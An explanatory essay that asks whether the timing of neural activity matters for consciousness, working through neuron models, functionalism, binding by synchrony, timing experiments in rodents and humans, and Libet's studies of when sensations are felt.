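# Does the timing of neural activity matter for consciousness and the sense of agency?

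## What would it mean for the timing of neural activity to matter?

Nerve cells, or neurons, communicate by brief electrical pulses, and the effect of a pulse depends on when it arrives. Timing therefore influences much of what a brain does, from locating a sound to catching a ball. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether timing matters for consciousness in its own right, or only because a brain with the wrong timing would do the wrong things. The same question arises about the feeling of controlling one's actions.

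Consciousness here means having experience. The usual definition comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote in 1974 that an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism. The neuroscientist Anil Seth adopts this definition in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* and distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, which concerns what a system can do. The sense of agency is the feeling of causing and controlling an action and its effects, as when a person flicks a switch and the light comes on.

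"Identity" has two common senses in this field. It can mean being the same experiencing subject at two different times, such as before and after a night's sleep. It can also mean the self-other distinction, which is treating one's own body and actions differently from the rest of the world. The physiologist Riccardo Fesce uses the second sense in *The emergence of identity, agency and consciousness from the temporal dynamics of neural elaboration* (2024) and traces the distinction to the way nervous systems handle delays. Fesce uses "agency" to mean being the author of one's acts, which an animal could be without feeling anything.

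### Spikes, delays and summation

Neurons send pulses called action potentials, or spikes, which last 1–2 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) and have an amplitude of about 100 millivolts. A given neuron's spikes all look much alike, so their shape carries no information. Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues write in the textbook *Neuronal Dynamics* that the number and timing of spikes are what matter. A spike travels along the neuron's output fibre, the axon, to junctions called synapses, where it triggers the release of a chemical. The chemical crosses a tiny gap and opens channels in the receiving cell, and ions flow in and briefly change the cell's voltage. At an excitatory synapse, the voltage rises towards the threshold at which the cell fires its own spike, while at an inhibitory synapse it moves away from that threshold.

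The conduction delay is the time a spike takes to travel from its starting point near the cell body to a given synapse. As *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome* explains, it depends on the length of the path and on the speed of conduction, which is higher in thick axons and in those sheathed in myelin, a fatty insulator. Crossing the synapse adds about a millisecond. Signals that two neurons send at the same moment may therefore reach a third at different moments, and vice versa. Fesce gives an example in which stimuli strike two neurons 2 milliseconds apart, and the earlier signal has to pass through two extra neurons, which delay it by about 2 milliseconds. The circuit responds to this particular sequence because its delays make the two signals arrive together.

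Coincidence matters because a single input is rarely enough to make a neuron fire. Gerstner and colleagues put the effect of one excitatory input at about 1 millivolt and the threshold at 20–30 millivolts above the cell's resting voltage, so some 20–50 spikes must arrive within a short window. Inputs add up only if the later ones arrive before the effect of the earlier ones has leaked away. The membrane time constant measures this leak as the time the voltage takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value. *Timescales of Multineuronal Activity Patterns Reflect Temporal Structure of Visual Stimuli* gives a range of 5 to 30 milliseconds for this constant.

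Inhibition can make the window much shorter. In the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, a signal from the thalamus (a relay station deeper in the brain) excites both a cell and an inhibitory neighbour. The neighbour's signal reaches the cell about 1 millisecond later and cuts off the rise in voltage. According to Fesce, only inputs within about 1 millisecond of each other then add up. When the thalamic neuron fires repeatedly, the inhibition weakens and the window widens again to several milliseconds, as happens during slow-wave sleep. Two spikes the same interval apart can therefore add up in one brain state but not in another.

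### Five temporal properties

"Timing" covers several properties that can come apart. Suppose that neurons A, B and C fire at 0, 5 and 20 milliseconds.

- **Order** is which comes before which: here A, then B, then C.
- **Spacing** is the size of the intervals: 5 and 15 milliseconds, or a ratio of 1 to 3. Fixing the spacing of a known sequence leaves its order alone, but many different spacings share one order.
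- **Synchrony** is firing at nearly the same moment, within a stated window. A and B are synchronous if the window is 10 milliseconds and not if it is 2.
- **Absolute rate** is how fast the whole process runs by an outside clock. If A, B and C fired at 0, 5 and 20 seconds, the order and the ratio of the intervals would survive.
- **Freedom from gaps** means that the process never stops partway. If everything in the brain froze for an hour after B fired, and then carried on from exactly the same state, there would be a gap by the outside clock that left no trace in any neuron.

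Relative timing is the order and relative spacing of events, whatever their overall speed. Questions about rate and gaps are natural to ask about computers, though they sound fanciful for brains. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) ask whether an experience would stretch across a 1,000-year pause in the computation behind it, or whether the subject would feel nothing during the pause.

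### A neuron with two inputs

A simple model shows which of these properties affect a single cell. The section *Integrate-And-Fire Models* of *Neuronal Dynamics* describes the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which models the cell membrane as a leaky capacitor. A short input makes the voltage jump, after which it decays exponentially towards its resting value. If the voltage reaches a fixed threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets.

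Let each of two inputs raise the voltage by 6 millivolts, with a time constant of 10 milliseconds and a threshold 10 millivolts above rest. Real inputs are far weaker and real thresholds higher; the exaggeration lets two inputs stand in for dozens. If the second input arrives an interval Δ after the first, and τ is the time constant, the voltage above rest just after the second input is

6 + 6 × e^(−Δ/τ) millivolts.

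At an interval of 2 milliseconds, 4.9 millivolts of the first rise remain, so the total reaches 10.9 millivolts and the neuron fires. At 10 milliseconds, only 2.2 millivolts remain, so the total reaches 8.2 millivolts and the neuron does not fire. The neuron fires only if the interval is shorter than about 4 milliseconds. The table also shows what happens if the processes run a thousand times slower.

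| Interval between inputs | Time constant | Voltage above rest after second input | Spike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 10 milliseconds | 10.9 mV | Yes |
| 10 milliseconds | 10 milliseconds | 8.2 mV | No |
| 2 seconds | 10 seconds | 10.9 mV | Yes |
| 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 8.2 mV | No |
| 2 seconds | 10 milliseconds | 6.0 mV | No |

The formula contains the interval only as a fraction of the time constant, so slowing both by the same factor doesn't change whether the neuron spikes. Slowing the inputs but not the leak, as in the last row, prevents the spike. The outcome here therefore depends on the timing of the inputs relative to the leak, not on the absolute rate. Swapping the order of the inputs also makes no difference, but only because they are equally strong. Pausing the inputs doesn't affect the outcome if the leak pauses too. If only the inputs pause, the rise from the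 first input has almost disappeared after 50 milliseconds.

This result holds for a neuron whose inputs slow down with it, but the world outside a living brain does not slow down with the brain. A fly moving at 2 metres per second, the speed Fesce uses, covers 2 centimetres during a neural delay of 10 milliseconds. In a brain a thousand times slower, the delay would be 10 seconds and the fly would cover 20 metres. Absolute rate therefore greatly affects what an animal can do, unless its surroundings slow down too.

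### Functionalism and content-based accounts

Functionalism gives one way to decide whether the slowed neuron is still doing the same thing. It is the view that the right functional organisation is enough for a mental state, whatever the system is made of. A system's functional organisation is the pattern of causal relations among its inputs, internal states and outputs. On this view, pain is whatever state results from injury, causes wincing and complaint, and combines with other states such as the wish to make it stop. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) compare this with defining a heart as something that pumps blood, whether it is made of muscle or plastic.

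Computational functionalism, the narrower view that the relevant organisation is a computation, appears to leave little role for timing. In the standard theory of computation, which goes back to Alan Turing, a computation is a series of steps, and only their order matters. Noema's *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* quotes Seth as saying that a microsecond or a million years could pass between two steps without changing the computation.

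Functionalism in general does not have this consequence. A functionalist may count the intervals between events among the causal relations that make up a system's functional organisation, and Seth lists fine-grained timing among the things a non-computational functionalist could appeal to. Brendan Ritchie and Colin Klein argue in *Computing in the nick of time* that even a computation can have timing built into it. Their example is the video game Pac-Man on the Atari 2600 console. The console's processor had to update the picture while the television's electron beam was drawing it, at one line every 63.6 microseconds. A program that produced the right values too early or too late would have failed. Campero and colleagues think that cases like this call for a richer idea of computation, which computational functionalists could accept without giving up the spirit of their view. "The same functional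 organisation" is therefore ambiguous until one says whether the organisation includes the intervals.

A content-based account holds that experience depends on what neural activity represents, including the times it represents, and not on when the activity occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2018) uses a working definition on which a sensory neuron's activity represents the stimulus feature that drives it, such as a direction of motion. Activity might represent times too, and the time it represents need not be when it happens. A diary entry can record that the rain came before the wind even if it mentions the wind first. Likewise, on a content-based account, experiencing a flash as coming before a bang requires activity that represents the flash as earlier, but the activity for the flash need not come first. Functionalists can accept this,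 and many do, because they think what a state represents depends on its causal role.

### Causal and constitutive roles

Both kinds of account allow that timing can play a causal role by changing which neurons fire or what they come to represent. They disagree about whether timing also plays a constitutive role, meaning that it is part of what makes an experience exist or be as it is, even when organisation and content stay the same. Baking time has only a causal role in making bread, since a faster oven that produced the same crumb and crust would do as well. The spacing of the beats in a waltz has a constitutive role because it is part of what makes the music a waltz.

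In the two-input neuron, timing played a causal role, because moving one input by 8 milliseconds, without adding or weakening any, removed the spike. To show the same for an experience, an experimenter would have to shift spikes in a living brain without changing their number or strength, and find that later firing changed and the person's experience changed with it. That is difficult in practice. Cariani and Baker (2022), in *Time Is of the Essence*, warn that a treatment that abolishes synchrony may also disrupt other responses that the function needs, so that synchrony looks like the cause when it isn't. They mention the drug picrotoxin, which abolishes rhythmic firing in the olfactory system of insects and impairs fine but not coarse discrimination between odours. Picrotoxin works by blocking inhibition, so an experimenter has to rule out that the weaker inhibition impaired discrimination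 directly.

A constitutive role would be harder to show, because the experimenter would need two cases with the same organisation and content but different timing and experiences. Suppose that the spike of the two-input neuron is the step that leads a person to see a flash and report it. The person reports a flash when the first input comes 2 milliseconds before the second, but reports nothing when the gap is 10 milliseconds. The near-coincidence may only have made the neuron fire, and the firing then produced the experience, or the near-coincidence may itself have been part of seeing the flash. Both hypotheses predict this result, because the shift changed the timing and the firing together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about brain lesions: if removing a neural state abolishes an experience, the state may have caused the experience, constituted it or been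 identical to it.

One could try to separate the two by keeping the inputs 10 milliseconds apart and injecting enough current to supply the missing 1.8 millivolts when the second one arrives. The neuron would then fire at the same moment as in the successful case, and everything downstream would happen as before, including the person saying "I saw a flash". But the report would no longer be evidence of whether losing the near-coincidence had taken anything out of the experience, because the same spikes would produce the same speech either way. If the report had changed, some part of the functional organisation would have changed too. The same problem applies to other behaviour and bodily responses, because they are also outputs.

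Experiments can still count against a constitutive claim. If the claim is that synchrony within some window is part of what an experience is, one clear case of that experience without the synchrony would refute it. But finding the two together, however often, would not rule out that the synchrony only causes the experience, so much of the argument for and against a constitutive role relies on thought experiments. Philosophers stipulate that the function stays fixed and ask whether the experience would have to change if the timing did. For example, they imagine that the two halves of a brain fire on different days.

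## Must neurons fire together for features to be seen as one thing?

Some neurons in the visual system fire most for a certain colour, others for an edge at a certain angle or for motion in a certain direction, and these neurons often lie in separate parts of the cortex. Yet someone who looks at a red square next to a blue circle sees the red as belonging to the square. The binding problem is how the brain keeps track of which features go together.

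A neuron for every combination of features would show which features belong together, but this would take many more neurons. Ten colours, ten shapes and ten positions need 30 neurons if each neuron stands for one feature, and 1,000 if each stands for a combination. Adding ten directions of motion raises these numbers to 40 and 10,000. Single-feature neurons could instead represent the scene together. This works for one object but fails for two, because the neurons for red, blue, square and circle all fire both for a red square with a blue circle and for a blue square with a red circle.

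According to *From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts*, Charles Legendy, Peter Milner and Christoph von der Malsburg independently proposed a way around both difficulties: neurons that represent features of the same object fire together, and neurons that represent different objects fire at unrelated times. The table gives possible spike times, in milliseconds, for two scenes, assuming that each neuron fires 40 times a second, or once every 25 milliseconds.

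| Neuron | Red square, blue circle | Red circle, blue square |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0, 25, 50 | 0, 25, 50 |
| Blue | 12, 37, 62 | 12, 37, 62 |
| Square | 0, 25, 50 | 12, 37, 62 |
| Circle | 12, 37, 62 | 0, 25, 50 |

Every neuron fires three times in each scene, so you can't tell the scenes apart by counting spikes. But the square neuron fires at the same time as the red neuron in one scene and the blue neuron in the other.

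The two-input neuron with a 10-millivolt threshold could pick up this difference if it were connected to the neurons for red and square. When the square is red, the inputs coincide, the voltage jumps by 12 millivolts and the neuron fires. When the circle is red, the inputs alternate and the voltage never gets above about 8.5 millivolts, so the neuron doesn't fire. But this neuron detects red squares, and a brain that relied on such detectors would again need one for each combination. In a 1974 passage reprinted in *Spectral dependence as a framework for neural coordination*, Milner suggested something more economical, that synchronous spikes add up better than scattered ones and that this could steer the signals from different objects into different paths.

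The neurophysiologist Wolf Singer and co-workers developed these ideas into the hypothesis of binding by synchrony. *Neural synchrony in cortical networks* describes a version in which neurons signal that they are related by firing within milliseconds of each other, and rhythmic activity in distant parts of the cortex keeps them in step. The rhythms are in the gamma band, roughly 30 to 80 cycles per second (hertz), and the best-known figure is 40 hertz. *High-frequency neural oscillations and visual processing deficits in schizophrenia* sets out a testable prediction of the hypothesis, that the same neurons should synchronise when their preferred features belong to one object but not when the features belong to different objects or to the background.

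Francis Crick and Christof Koch extended the idea to consciousness in 1990. They proposed that an object's features enter visual awareness when the neurons representing them fire in synchrony at around 40 hertz. But synchrony could solve the binding problem without having any special connection with consciousness. An animal has to sort features into objects to reach for one of them, and its brain might do that without any experience.

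### Recordings from cats and monkeys

In 1989, Charles Gray and Singer reported some of the earliest evidence from vision. They showed moving bars of light to cats and recorded from small groups of neurons in the visual cortex. The neurons fired rhythmically at gamma frequencies, in step with the local field potential, which is the summed electrical activity around the electrode.

Later that year the same group reported synchrony, with almost no lag, between sites 2–7 millimetres apart. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the scene where a stimulus can make it fire. According to *Finding synchrony in the desynchronized EEG*, neurons at the two sites could have receptive fields that didn't overlap, but they often preferred edges at almost the same angle. Synchrony was strongest when a continuous bar crossed both receptive fields.

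A continuous bar is one object, so the hypothesis predicts this result. But the neurons might also have fired together because they shared an input or were directly connected, whether or not the brain used this synchrony.

Andreas Kreiter and Singer published a sharper test in 1996. They recorded from pairs of sites in the middle temporal area, which processes motion, in awake macaque monkeys. The neurons at the two sites had overlapping receptive fields but preferred different directions of motion. They tended to synchronise when a single moving bar drove both groups, but synchrony was weak or absent when two bars moving in different directions drove them. Fixed wiring alone can't explain the change, because the neurons and their connections were the same in both conditions. But the stimuli differed, and so did the input that the neurons shared.

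The early recordings came from anaesthetised cats, so it mattered that the monkeys were awake. If those cats felt nothing, local synchrony in the visual cortex is not sufficient for experience. Crick and Koch wrote in 2003 that they no longer thought synchronised firing was sufficient. Some theories still predict synchrony between particular areas during conscious perception, and the Cogitate collaboration later tested that prediction.

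### Objections and replies

Michael Shadlen and Anthony Movshon criticised the hypothesis in *Synchrony Unbound* (1999). They argued that synchrony could at most label the answer to the binding problem. The brain must work out that the red belongs to the square before it can synchronise the neurons for "red" and "square", and the hypothesis did not explain how it does this. They also doubted that other neurons could detect the label. A cortical neuron receives a constant stream of spikes from many others, and many of these spikes arrive together by chance, so it would have trouble picking out the meaningful coincidences.

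Synchrony would only label features as belonging together, not explain how the brain groups them, but the brain may still need such a label. Once one part of the brain has grouped the features, other parts have to receive the result in some form. The doubt about whether neurons can detect synchrony is a more serious objection, because synchrony that no neuron responds to would have no effect on perception.

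*Principles of gamma synchrony predict figure–ground perception in texture stimuli* cites later recordings as evidence that the gamma frequency varies with the features of the stimulus, and that synchrony depends on the distance between parts of the image. If neurons responding to one part of an object oscillate at 40 hertz and those responding to another part at 50, two groups that start in step will be completely out of step 50 milliseconds later, so it's hard to see how their timing could mark the parts as belonging together.

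The same work replies that the variation in frequency helps with the sorting. Neighbouring groups of neurons synchronise if their frequencies are similar, while groups that are far apart or differ a lot in frequency do not. Neurons responding to a patch of similar texture would therefore synchronise with each other but not with those responding to its surroundings. This also partly answers the objection about labelling, since interactions between neurons would produce the grouping without an earlier process to work it out. The work supports the proposal with experiments and a computational model. The proposed principles predict how people pick out a figure from a textured background, which is a narrower task than assigning colours to shapes across a whole scene.

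Other researchers have proposed different roles for synchrony. According to the communication-through-coherence hypothesis, two groups of neurons exchange signals more effectively when their rhythms are aligned, so the brain can allow or block communication by changing the alignment. *Surface color and predictability determine contextual modulation of V1 firing* cites findings that distant visual areas align their gamma rhythms mainly when they process a stimulus the animal is attending to, and that closer alignment is associated with better performance. *Spike synchrony as a measure of Gestalt structure* instead treats synchrony as a sign that the stimulus fits a familiar pattern. It also mentions the view that synchrony is only a by-product of brain activity. This is hard to settle with recordings alone, because synchrony could track a stimulus equally closely whether it is a mechanism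 or a by-product.

### Shifting activity by a few milliseconds

Experimenters can learn more by changing the firing times themselves. In *Millisecond-scale differences in neural activity in auditory cortex can drive decisions*, Yang, DeWeese and colleagues (2008) stimulated the auditory cortex of rats directly, through pairs of implanted electrodes. The rats had to choose between two responses depending on whether the electrodes pulsed at the same time or one after the other. They could do this when the pulses were only 3 milliseconds apart.

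Both electrodes were active in either case, so the rats couldn't have relied simply on which one was on. But they may have told the two cases apart without perceiving an interval. Two pulses that arrive together can fire neurons that neither pulse would fire alone, so the simultaneous pair may have produced more activity downstream, or activity in different cells, and the rats could have responded to that. Timing would still have played a causal role, but through its effect on which neurons fired.

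The limit varies greatly across the cortex. Yang and Zador (2012), in *Differences in sensitivity to neural timing among cortical areas*, again used paired pulses. Rats could detect a difference of 1 millisecond in the barrel cortex, which receives signals from the whiskers, but needed 15 milliseconds in the visual cortex. Slower sense organs can't explain this difference, because the pulses went straight into the cortex.

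Experience also affects how well rats can distinguish fine timing differences in the barrel cortex. In *Behavioral Relevance of Fine Timing in Different Cortical Areas*, Yang (2010) reports that rats whose whiskers were trimmed from birth to adulthood were much worse at this. Yang and Zador found that training restored part of the ability.

Histed and Maunsell (2013), in *Cortical neural populations can guide behavior by integrating inputs linearly*, obtained a very different result in mice. They used optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons sensitive to light, to activate excitatory neurons in the visual cortex, and trained the mice to report the activation. Some light pulses lasted a few milliseconds and produced the extra spikes within a similarly short interval. Others spread the light over as much as 100 milliseconds. The mice's performance depended on the total amount of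 light. They did not detect the short pulses more easily, as they should have if synchronous spikes have more influence. Splitting the light into trains of pulses at different frequencies, including gamma, gave no advantage either.

Each neuron's firing rose only slightly, by an average of 1.1 spikes per second over the 100 milliseconds, or about one extra spike for every nine neurons. Histed and Maunsell attribute the result to noise in the cortex. The two-input neuron starts from rest and receives no other input, so a lone input always fails. In a living cortex, background activity keeps raising and lowering neurons' voltage, and at any moment a few are so close to the threshold that one weak input makes them fire. Suppose a weak pulse makes 1 neuron in 100 fire. Two such pulses will then produce about 2 extra spikes per 100 neurons, whether they come together or 50 milliseconds apart.

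This result counts against the general idea that synchronous spikes are more effective, which Milner's proposal relied on. It does not refute binding by synchrony, because the mice only had to notice that something had happened, and the total number of spikes is enough for that. The total is not enough to distinguish a red square and a blue circle from a red circle and a blue square, because it is the same for both scenes.

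### Smells as sequences

Smell is a better way to test whether animals can use a pattern in time. Sensory neurons in the nose send fibres to the olfactory bulb at the front of the brain, where fibres from neurons with the same type of receptor meet in small clusters called glomeruli. An odour activates a particular set of glomeruli, one after another, over about 10 to 200 milliseconds.

Rebello, McTavish and colleagues (2014), in *Perception of Odors Linked to Precise Timing in the Olfactory System*, tested whether mice can use the delays. They projected eight spots of light onto the olfactory bulbs of mice whose output neurons responded to light. Either all eight spots came on together, or the four at the back came on later than the four at the front. Both patterns had the same spot locations, spot durations and total amount of light. Thirsty mice got water for licking in response to the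 delayed pattern and a drop of salt solution for licking in response to the other.

With one presentation per trial, four mice told the patterns apart with more than 75% accuracy at delays as short as 150 milliseconds. When the light pattern followed every sniff, so the mice received it several times, five mice passed 75% at a delay of 13 milliseconds. Mice without light-sensitive neurons did no better than chance when the pattern was presented once.

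A delay also makes the whole pattern last longer, so the mice might have used its duration. To control for this, Rebello and colleagues ran a further experiment in which they recorded how a mouse's olfactory bulb responded to a fruity-smelling chemical, then played the recording back as a film of light onto the bulbs of other mice. Four mice could tell this film from a static version with the same duration and the same total light at each point, and were right about 75% of the time. They did as well after the experimenters had removed their eyes, so they weren't relying on seeing the light. Two mice were tested both with and without a random delay of up to 50 milliseconds after each sniff, and the delay made no significant difference. The timing of one part of the bulb relative to another therefore seems to have been enough for them to tell the patterns apart.

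These comparisons were all between a changing pattern and a static one. Chong, Moroni and colleagues (2020), in *Manipulating synthetic optogenetic odors reveals the coding logic of olfactory perception*, tested which features of a sequence matter. They trained mice to recognise an artificial odour, created by using light to activate six glomeruli in a fixed order. They then changed the glomeruli or their timing and measured how often the mice still treated the result as the odour they had learned. According to Scientific American's *The Brain Interprets Smell like the Notes of a Song*, replacing the first glomerulus in the sequence reduced recognition by 30%, while replacing the last reduced it by only 5%.

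The timing of the glomeruli relative to one another also mattered, but the start time of the sequence relative to the sniff made little difference. Chong and colleagues could predict the responses with a model that compares each new sequence with a stored template. The model adds up mismatches in place and relative timing, giving more weight to those early in the sequence, and a higher total makes recognition less likely.

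An odour in this experiment is therefore a single thing that the mouse recognises, even though its parts become active at different times, and these timing differences help determine which odour it is. This counts against the view that parts must always fire together to form a whole. But the result concerns the olfactory bulb, and neurons deeper in the brain may turn the sequence into synchronous activity. We also don't know what the mice experienced. The senior researcher, Dmitry Rinberg, told Scientific American that the team had no idea whether the artificial odour was like an apple or an orange, or whether it was pleasant.

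### Letters traced on the visual cortex

A small electric current applied to the visual cortex makes a person see a spot of light, called a phosphene, whose position depends on where the electrode is. Engineers have long hoped to restore some sight to blind people by stimulating many points at once, so that the phosphenes form a picture like pixels on a screen. In *Dynamic Stimulation of Visual Cortex Produces Form Vision*, Beauchamp, Oswalt and colleagues (2020) compared stimulating the electrodes all at once with stimulating them one after another, as if tracing a letter on someone's palm. They tested sighted people who had electrodes in place before epilepsy surgery and two blind people with visual implants.

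Participants recognized shapes well when the electrodes were stimulated in sequence. One sighted participant could draw the four letter-like shapes that the researchers traced, and identified 15 of 23 in a test where guessing would have given about 6. A blind participant with six electrodes named 37 of 40 patterns correctly from a set of four. The same person still told upward lines from downward ones in 26 of 30 trials when the patterns came at 86 per minute. When the researchers swept current smoothly across five electrodes in 400 milliseconds, the participant said it was "like a line being drawn".

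Simultaneous stimulation never produced a recognisable letter. The phosphenes tended to merge, and one sighted participant saw just two large spots when five electrodes were active. With no shapes to score, Beauchamp and colleagues could not measure how much better sequential stimulation worked. With the other blind participant, they produced seven different shapes from five electrodes by varying the sequence.

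Because of a technical limit, this participant's implant could move from one electrode to the next only about every 2 seconds, so a shape took about 10 seconds. The participant saw separate flashes instead of the continuous stroke the first blind participant had seen, and had to put the letter together over several seconds. They still named 14 of 15 patterns correctly. The slow stimulation is like slowing the inputs to a neuron without slowing its leak, because the rest of the brain carried on at its usual speed.

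Electrodes are too crude for the failure of simultaneous stimulation to show that synchrony prevents binding. A letter T normally activates neurons that prefer vertical and horizontal edges, whereas a current activates every nearby neuron, whatever its preference, and currents from neighbouring electrodes interact. Beauchamp and colleagues suggest that stimulating electrodes in sequence avoids some of this interference and engages motion-processing circuits, which can help people see form. Their experiment shows that a person can see a single shape when the neurons for its parts become active one after another in the early visual cortex. If binding requires synchrony, the synchrony must arise in some later response to the stimulation.

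### Why the results differ

The animals had different tasks in these experiments. Histed and Maunsell's mice could succeed by adding up all the extra spikes, so there was no reason for timing to help. Yang and colleagues rewarded rats for distinguishing two arrangements in time, and the mice in the smell experiments had to recognise a sequence or tell it from a static pattern. The results are compatible, because the same brain area could use timing in one task and not in another. In the visual cortex, rats could detect a 15-millisecond difference in timing, even though mice detecting activity there gained nothing from synchrony.

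The areas also normally handle different signals, since information from a rat's whiskers and ears changes within milliseconds, whereas visual information changes more slowly. Yang and Zador suggest that each area adapts to the structure of its own input, and the effect of trimming the whiskers supports this. The drop from 150 to 13 milliseconds in Rebello and colleagues' experiments suggests that repetition also matters. The method matters too, because a strong electrical pulse makes many neurons near the electrode fire at once, while Histed and Maunsell's faint light only nudged neurons that were already firing irregularly.

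Experiments with sound also suggest that fine timing matters in hearing. In *Distinct millisecond-scale click-train patterns evoke discriminable behavioral and neural responses*, people heard trains of clicks with the same average interval but different patterns, and could reliably tell several of them apart. In rats, neurons at several levels of the auditory system responded differently to the patterns. Cooling the auditory cortex, which temporarily reduces its activity, made neurons in the auditory thalamus less sensitive to the differences, so this sensitivity depends partly on feedback from the cortex. The cooling tested the causal role of that feedback, but the experimenters changed the timing of the clicks and did not directly change the timing of the neurons' activity. Listeners may also have used differences in sound frequency, because the patterns contain different mixtures of frequencies.

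### Did any experiment keep function fixed?

None of these experiments carried out the swap in the table, which would be the most direct test of binding by synchrony. A person would look at a red square and a blue circle while an experimenter shifted the spikes of the shape neurons by half a cycle, without adding or removing any. If the person then saw a red circle and a blue square, this would show that synchrony has a causal role in binding. If the person still saw a red square and a blue circle, this would be strong evidence against the hypothesis, at least for those neurons. Until someone does this experiment, the claim that neurons must fire together for features to appear as one thing remains unproven, and the successes with sequences in smell and vision make it less plausible as a general rule.

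Even a successful swap would leave the constitutive question open, because the person would give a different report. The experiments in which rats responded differently when the pulses were 3 milliseconds apart, and people named a different letter when the sequence changed, leave it open too. In each case timing altered what the brain did, so functionalists and their opponents can both accept the result. Equal amounts of stimulation do not guarantee equal function. Rebello and colleagues point out that equal light would produce equal numbers of spikes only if firing rose in proportion to brightness, and even equal numbers of spikes could have different effects downstream.

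The blind participant with the slow implant could still name letters, although the experience had become a series of flashes. But their outputs still differed along with the experience, because they described separate flashes while the participant with the faster stimulation described a line. They were also different people with different implants.

Histed and Maunsell's experiment comes closest to the required design, because changing the timing of the spikes didn't affect how well the mice detected the stimulation. If detecting it involved an experience, then the mice could have that experience without tight synchrony among the stimulated neurons. The experiment can't show whether the experience stayed the same, because a short pulse and a long one might have felt different to a mouse that could only respond to both in the same way.

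## Does the time of an experience match the time of the neural activity behind it?

People can say when something seemed to happen, but their answers do not always match the order of events. If someone touches your toe a few tens of milliseconds before your nose, the two touches feel simultaneous. Arstila's *Time markers and temporal illusions* uses cases like this to distinguish three times. Event time is when something happens in the world, subjective time is when it seems to happen, and brain time is when the neural activity behind the experience occurs.

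The signal from the toe has further to travel, so both signals may reach the cortex at about the same time. This would explain the illusion if the order in which events seem to happen follows the order of the neural activity behind them, a claim that Arstila calls temporal isomorphism. Content-based accounts reject this claim as a general rule, because they hold that neural activity can represent a time other than the time at which it occurs.

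### Libet's half second

The physiologist Benjamin Libet looked for a gap between when an experience seems to happen and when the neural activity behind it occurs. He studied awake patients with electrodes in their brains, most of whom had movement disorders or chronic pain. Electrical pulses to the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, made patients feel a tingling in a part of the body such as the hand. Libet, Wright and colleagues (1979) report in *Subjective Referral of the Timing for a Conscious Sensory Experience* that, at the weakest effective current, the train of pulses had to last about 500 milliseconds to be felt. If the train was 10–20% shorter, patients were certain they felt nothing.

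One pulse to the skin was enough to cause a sensation, but Libet suspected that it too had to set off about 500 milliseconds of cortical activity before the person felt anything. He had some evidence for this, since according to *Postdiction*, a train of pulses to the cortex could suppress the sensation from a weak skin pulse even when the train came 200–500 milliseconds later.

Libet and colleagues tested the idea by asking patients which of two sensations began first. Suppose a train of pulses to the cortex starts at 0 milliseconds and a skin pulse follows at 200. If both need 500 milliseconds to produce a sensation, the patient should feel the cortical tingling at 500 and the skin pulse at 700. The six patients, who each completed few trials, usually reported feeling the skin pulse first, even when it came 400 milliseconds or more after the train began.

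Libet and colleagues proposed that the experience of a skin pulse arises late but seems to have happened earlier. A skin pulse produces a sharp electrical response in the somatosensory cortex after about 15 milliseconds. They suggested that this response marks the time at which the touch later seems to have occurred. Alternatively, a skin pulse may not need the half second.

They could test this because the sharp early response follows pulses to the medial lemniscus but not weak pulses to the surface of the cortex. The medial lemniscus is a bundle of fibres that carries touch signals up towards the thalamus. Pulses there also have to continue for some time before the patient feels anything, so if the proposal is right, the sensation should arise late but seem early. The experimenters raised the current until the shortest train of pulses that the patient could feel lasted about 200 milliseconds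 at both sites.

| Site of stimulation | Minimum train for a sensation | Sharp early response in cortex? | When the sensation seemed to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 1–3 pulses | Yes | Almost at once |
| Medial lemniscus | 200 milliseconds or more | Yes | About the start of the train |
| Surface of cortex | 200 milliseconds or more | No | Roughly the end of the minimum train |

The best lemniscus data came from two patients who had lived with their electrodes for years. Stimulating the lemniscus produced a sensation that seemed to start about as early as one from the skin, and the statistical analysis made a 200-millisecond lag very unlikely. In the three patients whose cortical results the team could analyse the same way, the cortical sensation lagged by 95 milliseconds to more than 300. Libet and colleagues acknowledged that cortical sensations began less sharply than those from the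 skin, which could have biased the comparison by making them seem later than they were.

### Did the experience really arrive late?

Gomes (1998), in *The Timing of Conscious Experience*, argues that Libet confused the time needed to build up an effective stimulus with the time the brain takes to respond to it. Libet's data support this distinction. When the minimum train needed to produce a sensation was 200 milliseconds, patients judged that the sensation from a 500-millisecond train to the brain lasted as long as one from a 300-millisecond train to the skin. The first 200 milliseconds seem to have prepared the cortex without contributing any sensation. The minimum also varied greatly with the pulse rate, rising to 5–10 seconds at 8 pulses per second, which is implausibly long as a delay in feeling an ordinary touch.

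On this reading, one would expect patients to feel the skin pulse first, because a pulse at 200 milliseconds comes 300 milliseconds before the cortical train becomes effective. The patients who felt it first were therefore not reversing the order.

The lemniscus results are harder for Gomes to explain. Suppose a weak skin pulse takes 230 milliseconds to reach awareness, and cortical stimulation takes the same time after a 200-millisecond build-up. The skin sensation then comes first, at 230 milliseconds rather than 430, as patients reported. But for the lemniscus sensation to coincide with the skin sensation, it must come only 30 milliseconds after its own 200-millisecond build-up. Libet objected that the delay after build-up should be the same for all three sites. Gomes (2002) replied that pulses to the lemniscus, unlike those to the surface of the cortex, evoke a series of responses in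 the cortex, which might shorten the delay. This is possible, but the delays would have to differ by about the right amount. Libet's explanation requires a mechanism for referring experiences back in time. Two patients are too few to decide between the two explanations.

Gomes accepts that awareness takes a while. In most patients, the cortical train could suppress a skin sensation only if it started within 125–200 milliseconds of the skin pulse. The train may have needed up to 100 milliseconds to take effect, so awareness of a barely detectable touch seems to take at least 125–300 milliseconds. Stronger touches resisted suppression at shorter intervals, so they may reach awareness sooner.

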